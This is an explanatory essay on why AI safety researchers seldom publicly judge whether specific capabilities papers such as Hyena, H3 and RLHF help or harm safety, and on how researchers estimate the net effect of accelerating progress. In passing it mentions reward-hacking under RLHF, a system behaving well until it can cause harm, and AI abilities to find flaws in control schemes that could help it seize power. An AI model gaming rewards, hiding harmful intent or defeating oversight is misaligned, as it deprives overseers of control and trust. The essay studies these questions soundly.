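# Why alignment researchers avoid judging whether specific capabilities papers help or hurt safety

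## What counts as a verdict, and how far researchers avoid giving one

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Many of them believe that AI is advancing faster than anyone is learning to control it, and they often say so about the field as a whole. The common impression is that they seldom say in public whether a particular paper increased or reduced the danger. How accurate that impression is, and what would explain the pattern, are open questions.

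An exchange from March 2023 about Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates this behaviour. *Core views* explained why Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expected rapid progress in AI and how it meant to make that progress safe. It also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work, and a reader there asked how Anthropic decides what to publish and what to keep private.

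The reader's example, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), was one month old. It proposed a replacement for attention, the central operation of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. Attention compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Hyena instead uses long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum over all the earlier inputs, and multiplies the results by other signals computed from the same text. The computation it needs grows only a little faster than the text's length. At about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation. At 64,000 tokens, it ran a hundred times faster than a highly optimised version of attention.

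The reader was interested in a credit in the announcement by Poli and colleagues. They listed "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" among the things without which their work would not have been possible, after earlier long-sequence models and earlier work on convolutions. The group had refined its design on small puzzles, such as recalling which item had followed another earlier in a sequence, and some of those puzzles came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Anthropic staff had written part of that interpretability research. Papers that Anthropic had published to improve safety had therefore helped an outside group build a more efficient kind of model, and the reader wondered whether more such papers should stay private.

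Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that "a detailed discussion of what we regard as safe to publish" would not be responsible. He instead explained that Anthropic treats no research area as safe to publish wholesale. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and it has a formal review for difficult cases. The reader had also asked for his thoughts on Hyena. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts Olah among the first people to attempt a systematic programme for opening up the "black box" of neural networks, so few people were better placed to say how much interpretability had helped Hyena and whether it mattered. Olah did not answer the question about Hyena or say why he left it out. It is unclear whether he had an opinion of the paper and withheld it.

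### The terms

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train and run. Hyena is a clear example. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to find out whether they do. Alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with the systems' aims and conduct. These definitions classify work by its purpose, whatever its effect. When safety research speeds up general AI progress as a side effect, researchers call the speed-up a capabilities externality.

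Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), distinguish three ways in which interpretability could have such an effect. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. A finding might give somebody else the idea for a better design. Or interpretability tools might let developers test and correct their models faster. They had two examples of a finding that passed on an idea: two recent capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on "induction heads" had been a core motivation. (An induction head is a component of a transformer that spots a repeated pattern and continues it.)

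A verdict is a public statement that a named paper or technique makes a good outcome from AI more or less likely on balance. The reader who commented under Anthropic's post classified Hyena as "AI Capabilities" but did not judge its overall effect. Saying that Hyena speeds up progress would not be a verdict either, because someone could say so and still expect the benefits to outweigh the harm.

A few technical terms come up often in these disputes. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly,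 and it did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants.

### Five kinds of judgement

Researchers judge research all the time, but they share some judgements far more freely than others, and many only in private. Hobbhahn and Chan describe a "floating google doc economy" in which authors send drafts to a few people they trust to keep them confidential. They also mention having talked to so many people about the dangers of publishing that they lost track of whom to thank. Because opinions shared this way leave hardly any trace, an outsider can't tell a researcher who has no view of a paper from one who shares a firm view only with friends.

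Researchers also judge a paper's effects when they decide whether to publish their own work. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing findings with high capabilities potential with a small number of trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Anthropic's review is a company-level example of the same kind of judgement. A researcher who withholds a result because it looks dangerous has in effect judged it harmful, but the public sees neither the judgement nor the paper. Some of the field's harshest assessments may therefore be unpublished.

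Researchers judge whole areas of research more openly than individual papers. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored areas out of ten for how much they help to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, for their educational value, and for their neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. Out-of-distribution robustness, which aims to make systems cope with inputs unlike those they trained on, got 1 for helpfulness and 4 for educational value. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to pursue goals rationally, got 3 and 8. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and hoped they would help students and established researchers who were thinking of changing fields. Publishing them took some courage, but an area has no single author to offend, and anyone working in a low-scoring area can think of their own project as the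 exception. A score of 1 also means only that an area helps little, not that any paper in it does harm.

People judge companies and their products more bluntly, naming them and stating the direction of the effect. In the comment thread where Olah declined to discuss publication criteria, one reader of Anthropic's statement wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "are nontrivially accelerating AI hype and progress" by racing each other. Another credited Anthropic with not releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT and called OpenAI's strategy of generating hype bad. That reader ranked a developer's options from best to worst: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, promoting it with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers amid publicity. A third gave a probability of about 30% that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone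 there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

Even so, readers don't always welcome this kind of criticism. An anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*. One commenter saw no need for an anonymous post, suspecting that Anthropic's staff were already thinking about such considerations. Another disliked the post but wanted somebody to write a more detailed one. The author came to dislike it too, and deleted most of it.

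Researchers seem to judge named papers least of all. Hobbhahn and Chan asked several people for their opinions on publishing interpretability research, and five of the answers are attributed by name. The five disagree a good deal. Nate Soares would like a large interpretability community that shares its findings internally and keeps them from the rest of the world, while Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability himself, is "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". All five gave opinions on the field, but none said whether the two capabilities papers that had drawn on Anthropic's research were good or bad for the world, although those papers were the most concrete evidence in the post. They were asked about interpretability, so their silence on the papers isn't a refusal, but it is typical of these discussions.

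### Whether the distinction between capabilities and safety survives

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) complains that many safety researchers talk as though every project were either capabilities work or safety work, and as though the task were to move people from one to the other. He calls this a false dichotomy, because "most concrete alignment work is capabilities work". Nielsen thinks AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the newspaper if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. He argues that RLHF and similar techniques made chatbots presentable, which attracted customers and investors and reassured governments. This speeds up the development of more dangerous systems. He also thinks the false dichotomy has sometimes led to bad funding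 decisions.

A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post reached a similar conclusion, arguing that understanding a network well enough to align it means understanding it well enough to improve it. In the commenter's view, neural-network theory is "all one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Some insights may favour alignment a little, but researchers would often learn which ones only years after publication.

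If this is right, a verdict that rests on the label "capabilities" or "safety" is worthless. The best reply is to drop the label and still ask whether the work helps or hurts safety. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a LessWrong post that does not mention Nielsen, accepts that the two categories are too broad to reason with. Even "interpretability" covers methods with quite different prospects, and a gain in capabilities may be a small improvement to an existing design or the discovery of a new one. The post therefore narrows the question to how much effort other people will spend exploiting a given technique for capabilities, and how the results would compare with a world in which its inventor had not published. The difference between those two worlds is the technique's counterfactual effect.

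Poli and colleagues might have found Hyena's design without the interpretability papers, because they built on an earlier model, H3, that had already shown how to use small artificial tasks in designing an architecture. But H3 also drew on the induction-heads research. People can argue about this in detail without first deciding what sort of research it was, which is enough to answer the charge that the distinction is meaningless. Nielsen's point about markets then becomes one of the effects to estimate. It doesn't determine whether the net effect is positive or negative, because a technique that speeds up AI might also improve safety by more than the lost time reduces it.

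Nielsen himself needs something like this distinction. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) takes up the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate protective ones, which nobody can do without telling them apart. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he warned that much alignment work "speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities", which is a judgement about the effects of an area of research. The reply to him doesn't make those effects any easier to estimate, and the commenter's remark about finding out years later applies fully to it.

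### How good the evidence for silence is

Nobody seems to have counted verdicts. To do so properly, someone would have to take a sample of capabilities papers, find everything safety researchers had written publicly about each, and compare the number of verdicts with how often those researchers comment on papers at all. The comparison matters because most papers in any field attract no public comment, so a low number alone would prove very little. Without a count, the evidence consists of individual cases, such as Olah's reply, and what researchers say about their own caution. Much of it comes from LessWrong and related sites in 2023. People there care about this question and like to argue, so if anything the sample probably makes researchers look more talkative than they are.

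Counterexamples are also easy to find. In September 2023 *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented the H3 paper as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. One commenter replied that Anthropic's "transformer circuits" research, the line of interpretability work behind the induction-heads findings, was net-negative, and expected the same of a solution to one of interpretability's central open problems. Chan disagreed. He said that, as far as he knew, no such borrowing from interpretability had led to a real capabilities advance, especially one that persisted in larger models, and that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. A few months earlier, James Payor had commented on a post by Chan and Hobbhahn that too much was being published that shouldn't be, and that the net effect looked "plausibly terrible". He gave transformer circuits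 as an example but, when pressed, agreed that the work was great and said he was glad to have read it. Elsewhere, researchers have argued openly over whether RLHF did more harm than good, and have objected to techniques that let models reason in internal numbers rather than words.

Alignment researchers do judge particular work, but mostly each other's, and mostly in comment threads and with hedges. In these threads, the commenters who called something net-negative were talking about transformer circuits, which is safety research by people in or near their own community. Commenters cited H3 and Hyena as evidence of the damage, but hardly anyone asked whether those two papers should have been published. Perhaps the commenters thought the answer was obvious, or thought the capabilities researchers would not listen. Verdicts on capabilities papers from outside the community look rarer, though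 nobody can say by how much without a count.

The possible explanations differ in what they would lead one to expect:

- The effect of a single paper may be too hard to estimate. Nanda thinks that tracking the indirect effects of interpretability research is "hard and likely ineffective and unhelpful". If that is the main reason, researchers should be about as unsure in private as they are in public.
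- A warning may advertise the thing it warns about. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* includes an aside to anyone who works out how to turn an interpretability technique into rapid capabilities gains: a public LessWrong post may not be the best way to alert colleagues. On this account researchers should talk freely about famous papers and keep quiet about obscure ones.
- Laboratories may restrict what their staff can discuss, as Olah's answer suggests. Independent researchers should then be noticeably more outspoken than employees.
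- Criticism may be bad for a career, since the author of a capabilities paper could be a future colleague, employer or reviewer. In that case people with secure positions, or with pseudonyms, should be the bluntest. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post believed that LessWrong rewards caution about capabilities more than is reasonable, which would push the other way, at least on that forum.
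- There may be little to explain. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of findings to account for most of the good and most of the harm. If so, silence about the great majority of papers is simply accurate, and the only silence that needs a reason is silence about the few that mattered.

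## How to estimate whether an advance helps or hurts

If the effect of a single paper is too hard to estimate, anyone who tries should quickly find that out. A few alignment researchers have tried, though they mostly estimated the effect of a whole kind of work, such as research on language-model agents. The steps would be the same for one paper, and the researchers published enough of their reasoning for others to dispute particular numbers.

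### Differential progress

These estimates rest on a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies down and speeding beneficial ones up, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology that promises large profits, because too many independent powers would have to keep to the ban, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, the principle would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated it for governments in *Differential technology development*, using low-emission technologies as an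 example of what societies have already chosen to bring forward.

In AI research, differential progress means advancing protective knowledge relative to dangerous knowledge, however fast both advance. A paper that brought dangerous AI a month closer would count as differential progress if it also moved safety research ahead by two months. Whether such a paper makes the world better off is a separate, harder question.

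The principle also doesn't specify which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He thought it would help against other risks, and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. He was much more pessimistic in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Betz (2017) mapped the book's arguments in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and identified its central thesis as the claim that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. Bostrom still held the same principle, under which his new estimate counts as a reason to slow the technology down.

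### What a day is worth

Judging whether a paper helps or hurts safety requires estimating its counterfactual effect on when dangerous AI arrives, how much it directly helps safety research, and, least obviously, how valuable time is at different dates. An advance that shortens the time available now may leave more time later, when researchers have better systems to study.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, gave numerical estimates for this question in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether language models could do dangerous things, particularly as agents, and had to decide how much to publish about what agents could and couldn't do. Some people who worried about an AI takeover thought that even measuring capabilities was counterproductive, because impressive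 results attract investment and developers learn which weaknesses to fix.

Suppose that better agents bring AI progress forward by one day. The world loses a day of preparation, which counts as −1. But somebody has now used up some of the easy improvements, so later progress is slower than it would have been, and the world gets back *c* days. If each of those later days is worth *v* present days, the net effect, in present days, is

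*cv* − 1

Christiano guesses at both numbers, though he does not write a formula. He puts *c* at 0.5 and says he is sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He thinks a day when AI systems are very powerful is probably about twice as good for technical safety work as a day in 2023, so *v* is about 2. His best guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which means the benefit and harm cancel out. With *v* held at 2, his range for *c* gives results from −1 to +0.8.

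*v* is no more certain. Christiano adds that a later day could "in many cases" be worth much more than two present ones. For policy work, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times, which would make *v* at least 4. In a February 2023 online discussion, he had estimated that most of the safety community's work at the time was worth a tenth or less of work done closer to a catastrophe. The table shows the net effect for different combinations.

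| | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 | *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *c* = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| *c* = 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +8 |

If none of the lost time comes back later, acceleration is harmful no matter how valuable later time is. Otherwise it breaks even when *v* equals 1/*c*, but nobody has measured either number, so both are guesses. To measure them, someone would need to know how fast AI would have advanced if history had gone differently (for *c*) and how much an extra day reduces the chance of a catastrophe nobody has yet seen (for *v*).

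Christiano's own statements are accordingly mixed. He says that losing a day now and getting half a day back later would "probably be a positive trade", which implies a *v* above 2. In the next sentence he says he is ambivalent about increasing investment and thinks it is harmful, though much less so than people might expect.

He also saw a direct safety benefit in agents. An agent built from a language model works through steps that people can read, and a good design lets a smaller model reach the same ability. He thought both made the system easier to oversee, and he expected such agents to become very useful before they seriously gamed their objectives. Taking this into account, he tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance. He still discouraged anyone from speeding them up for the sake of safety, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements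 and one more person would make little difference.

His estimate for information about capabilities was more lopsided. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing it were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, mainly because companies and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate a system. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

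Christiano did not discuss Hyena, the efficient architecture from early 2023, but these figures can be applied to it. He thought the used-up-gains effect was weaker for work that makes language models more efficient than for work on agents, which suggests a *c* below 0.5 for Hyena. If *v* is 2, the net effect is then negative, and Hyena has no obvious direct benefit for safety to offset it. Someone who accepts these values would conclude that Hyena is slightly harmful per day of acceleration, but someone who thinks *v* is 4 and *c* is 0.4 gets +0.6 from the same reasoning, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

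### Overhang and momentum

The argument for a positive *c* rests on overhang, the unused potential for quick improvement that builds up when people neglect an easy line of work. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on making language models larger. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and agent design mattered a great deal, then a small extra investment could produce a sudden, large improvement. Doing the work early makes that improvement more gradual. In OpenAI's early days, people there used a similar argument about hardware. They feared that if AI came later, developers would have far more computing power available and could scale AI up explosively.

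Bostrom's 2014 book contains a related argument. As Betz reconstructs it, society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that begins early starts from more primitive technology and takes longer to succeed, so people spend longer preparing. The conclusion is that someone should start a serious effort to build superintelligence in order to reduce the danger.

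Christiano pointed out that *c* can't be positive for everything. Speeding up every part of AI development by a day brings the outcome a day closer, so the average *c* across all kinds of progress must be zero. He expected *c* to be above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computer chips, where heavy investment leaves less room to catch up later. A negative *c* means that speeding up one part of the work by a day shortens the whole timeline by more than a day. At *c* = −0.5 and *v* = 2, the net effect is −2.

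Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, took the opposing view in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which responded to Christiano's earlier writing and appeared a few months before his post. Conjecture argued that progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so a small push early on can bring the first lethal system much closer.

A commenter objected that the "small increase" on the graph equalled a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe. The commenter also said, correctly, that compounding adds nothing to the estimate on an exponential curve. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 1%. The field would have taken about five days to gain that 1% without the discovery, so every later milestone arrives about five days sooner, whether the discovery comes this year or in ten years. The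 same reasoning works for any curve on which the pace depends only on the level already reached. A jump on such a curve moves the field to where it would have been a little later, so *c* is exactly zero.

Both overhang and momentum depend on how everything else responds, including investment, chip production and the supply of trained people. If those lag behind, the field has to wait for them, and the world regains some time. If an impressive result brings them in early, the world loses more time than the result itself saved the field. Conjecture was describing this second possibility when it told the commenter that a discovery might attract $2 billion of extra investment, which would grow at 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. The commenter asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars, and why the same discovery should be worth as much later as it is now. Christiano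 thought that better-looking AI does speed up these other processes, but by less than the original gain, because training people and building products take time however enthusiastic people are.

In the same thread, someone from AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies progress, described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other fields. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which would put *c* near zero and be evidence against both sides. The commenter called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Christiano wrote in July that the last ten years of AI pointed "pretty strongly" towards his view and that he hadn't really seen the alternative laid out, but he did not set out that evidence in the post.

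Another of Conjecture's commenters described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only thing preventing catastrophic AI, so closing it sooner would be bad. In the second, pressing a button delivers half of all the remaining research at once, then halts progress for as long as that research would have taken. Powerful AI would arrive on the same date, but people would have had years to study a system halfway there. Here *c* is 1, and pressing the button is good whenever time later is worth more than time now.

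Christiano considered something close to the bad case and reached a different conclusion from the commenter's. He thought that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, it would be even more important to notice this, so that people could stop at GPT-4 and use relatively safe models instead of building stronger ones. His conclusion depends on people being willing to stop once they know, which the commenter's did not allow for.

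### Whether somebody else would have done it

These figures are per day of acceleration, and a paper may cause hardly any acceleration. If another group would have published the same idea a week later, the paper speeds up progress by at most a week. Researchers call this replaceability and often give it as a reason not to worry about a particular result.

The best-known example in this debate is prompting a model to produce a chain of thought. Christiano reported that several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. He thought it did not spread then because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. On this account, publishing the idea in 2020 would have changed little, because the technique needed better models.

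Conjecture used nearly the same history to argue for keeping quiet. By its account, the technique was known for a few years mainly to a small circle around *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on language models. Laboratories began training models to use it only after it became public, and Conjecture believed that this delay had slowed progress drastically. One commenter doubted that the technique came from the game and said that laboratories had discussed the idea many times. The commenter argued that it caught on around the time of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, because models had become good enough to benefit, and that the delay had "almost ~0 effect on timelines".

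Both sides agree that there was a gap between the discovery of chain of thought and its widespread use. They disagree about whether the gap existed because few people knew of the technique or because it was not yet useful. Independent discovery shows that an idea is easy to have, which is good evidence that no single inventor was essential. It is much weaker evidence that the paper that popularized the idea made little difference, since that paper might still have brought widespread use forward by a year. To judge that paper, someone would have to know how well chain of thought worked on each year's models and how many developers would have tried it without the paper.

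Conjecture had two further objections to replaceability. Relatively few people work at the frontier of machine learning, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest for a long time. And if every alignment researcher reasons that somebody else would have done the work anyway, their small accelerations add up. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says mainstream work has a fairly high chance of speeding things up, but only by a few months, because somebody else would soon have had the idea. He thinks unusual work probably won't speed anything up, but if it does, it may do so by years. He advises caution about publishing either kind.

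### Work that cannot be hurried

Soares also gives the strongest reason to doubt that later time is worth more. He divides alignment research into parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, which has to happen in sequence. Observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel, since people can make observations independently. Finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals is mostly serial. He compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of rethinking. He also suspects that some fields need a new generation to grow up with the existing concepts and then replace them.

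His toy model assumes that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the work. If AI arrives two years earlier, the 25-year pieces will be unfinished, even if the speed-up somehow completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

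This is a disagreement about *v*. Christiano thinks later days are better because more people will be working on the problem, with more realistic systems to experiment on. Opponents of a pause in AI development make the same point, arguing that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. But if the bottleneck is serial, extra people and better experiments help little, and a later day is worth about the same as a present one. With *v* at 1, the net effect is *c* − 1, which is negative for every value of *c* in Christiano's range.

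Soares does not claim to know the real proportions. He says only that his actual model is more complicated and that serial time is a key resource in it. A commenter on Conjecture's post rejected the premise and complained that Soares had given no evidence for it. Historical analogies are weak support for it, because nobody knows whether alignment resembles general relativity or is closer to aircraft safety, where engineers learned a great deal from crashes. The distinction still matters, because two researchers can agree on how a capabilities paper changed the timeline but disagree about whether it did harm.

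Soares named no specific papers, but he felt relatively confident that a large share of the people who did capabilities work at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory, and justified it by its benefits for alignment, were doing more harm than good.

### When acceleration became harmful

Conjecture wanted to avoid case-by-case estimates. It argued that anyone who thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe should see speeding up public progress as obviously bad, and should make an exception only when the case for it is overwhelming. Conjecture didn't think a plausible argument was enough, because money and prestige reward people who find such arguments, and any one group can act on them without asking the others.

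A commenter replied that this asserted the burden of proof without arguing for it. The commenter said that nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was uniformly good, and that it would be strange to rule out anything with a bad side effect regardless of its benefits. Both positions have some merit. A high bar makes sense if researchers usually deceive themselves in the same direction, but the commenter, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and at a Berkeley research centre, felt more social pressure against capabilities work than towards it.

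Christiano's reply in the same discussion was more conciliatory than the post's title suggests. He thought that faster progress had probably been good for the world until about GPT-3, and probably bad from then on. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the field might have reached its 2023 level in 2018. Further growth would then have been slower, giving society longer to respond. In his July post, he similarly imagined humanity spending $250 million to train GPT-4 on the worse computers of 2012. Further progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate. He thought the balance had shifted by 2023, because people were finally investing in understanding AI and developers were already on course to scale it up very quickly.

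Conjecture agreed that there had been such a turning point but placed it at GPT-2, one model earlier. It concluded that the two sides had no large disagreement about the effects of progress. The remaining dispute was mostly about history. Conjecture believed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had set the field on the path of ever-larger language models, and that it might otherwise have taken a safer one. Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would one day decide he had been wrong about 2023 too, because really good safety work had not started until later.

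The discussion also produced an estimate of the capabilities externalities of safety research. A commenter multiplied three numbers:

- *A*, the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers, which the commenter put at 1% to 10%.
- *B*, how much those researchers speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
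- *C*, how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The guess was 10.

The product is between 1% and 10%, so accidental harm would cancel that share of the benefit of safety research. After further corrections, the commenter estimated about 1%. Avoiding every risky topic could easily lose more of that benefit, because ruling out 30% of possible subjects crowds everyone into the rest.

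The commenter knew that others would put *B* much higher. People worried about externalities often seemed to put it at 100%, and for good alignment work as high as ten times what a capabilities researcher would achieve. At ten times, the harm would be between one and ten times the benefit, and most safety research would be a mistake. The commenter also suspected that many people who called a piece of safety research net negative really thought it did not help with safety. In that case, the argument should be mainly about whether the research helps, and only secondarily about how much it speeds up AI.

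### Speeding up chosen skills

Recent proposals for differential progress focus on particular AI abilities. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which the research group labels as work in progress, suggests that an international project should control only the most dangerous kinds of training. The main risk it identifies is AI that can automate AI research, because progress could then become extremely fast. Only the project could use more than a set amount of computation to train systems meant to automate AI research or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could continue all other training. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase agreements to encourage AI that helps with forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and education.

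Somebody has to assign each ability to a list before the work exists. Researchers who hesitate to say whether a published paper did harm would have to predict the effect of an unpublished one. Forethought admits that the list of dangerous abilities might be incomplete, and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one. A reader asked where the line would run for AI that can do AI research. Forethought's general answer to such worries is that the law against financial fraud works without precisely defining every fraud, and that only a handful of companies could afford training runs on this scale. That may be enough for enforcement, but regulators usually recognise fraud by the harm to its victims, and the aim here is to act before anyone is harmed.

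Other researchers want to make AI better at the skills that safety research needs. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest making AI better at the messy conceptual parts of alignment, so that people can hand the research over to less capable and therefore safer models. Wei Dai has proposed improving AI's strategic competence, partly so that it could help arrange a pause, but has warned that this might make things worse. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this kind of progress. The index tests reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. It combines 1,461 expert-rated arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, 567 checks on whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, and 407 questions in decision theory. The best model scored 73.6, against an estimated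 ceiling of about 91.

A critic on LessWrong objected in 2026 that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and AI research in general. Models reason badly about vague questions and are unreliable when no correct answer is available to train on, so fixing either weakness would help both kinds of research. The critic's main example was the instruction to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers and later contributed to the development of reasoning models. Faster AI progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as persuading legislators. And a model that is very good at alignment research is of little use until people can trust it.

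A defender who had worked on a decision-theory dataset answered that training on one subject usually carries over to others less than outsiders expect. When the defender offered companies data to improve models at philosophy, their capabilities researchers often said it was too far from the tasks customers wanted. The defender also appealed to replaceability. Companies already put enormous effort into making AI good at AI research, so a few outsiders can hardly add to it, whereas almost nobody is working on philosophy. The critic had anticipated this argument and thought it hard to maintain three claims together: that the neglected skills are easy to improve, that they overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already found all the easy gains in general capabilities. The defender denied that the overlap is large.

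The defender volunteered an awkward consequence of the argument from neglect. Outsiders have the most influence over abilities that companies are not already pursuing, and some of those abilities, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to keep AI under control, could help an AI seize power. Improving neglected abilities could therefore do unusual good or unusual harm, because nobody else was going to do the work.

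Even the critic who called the approach "a bad bet" was not confident that its expected effect was negative. The critic said it would help to see a case in which someone improved a narrow ability of a language model by a method that did not work for other abilities. Cooper and colleagues' results bear on this a little. At three companies, including Anthropic and Google, the model that led on many outside benchmarks was not the company's best on the conceptual index, so the two kinds of ability aren't perfectly correlated. But scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, well before the index was published, which suggests that ordinary capabilities work was improving conceptual reasoning anyway.

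## The dispute over RLHF

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano defended his past research on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), where he gave a verdict on a specific technique. A commenter disagreed, and the two exchanged estimates of how many weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT.

### How RLHF works

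A newly trained language model only continues text. If somebody types a question, the model may answer it or may add five more questions, since both patterns are common on the web. Developers want helpful answers, but nobody can write a formula for helpfulness. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF trains the model on those preferences. Developers normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. RLHF then has three steps:

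1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices.
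3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually maximises *r* − β log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability the model now gives to an answer and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalises the model for drifting from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty.

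The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called it "just a vibe check". The reward model measures what looks good to raters, which may differ from a correct solution. If developers run the third step for too long, the language model finds answers that score well for bad reasons.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model useful, and it doesn't need the second network that RLHF uses. Much of the dispute is about how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning.

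### Why safety researchers built it

Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He did not expect this alone to be enough, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as AI assistants that help the human judges.

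Before 2017, he says, few people cared about these deeper problems. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection, so that people would start working on the problems that came next.

At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well. A language-model prototype that year did not look good enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who hoped to go beyond RLHF, started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it completed its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began applying it in production.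 Christiano left at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano gives several reasons why the early work was valuable:

- Most fields solve real problems one at a time. It is hard to interest people in a speculative problem that RLHF would not fix when nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem.
- Building the system tests predictions about how it will fail. He thought the safety community was "taking weak arguments too seriously".
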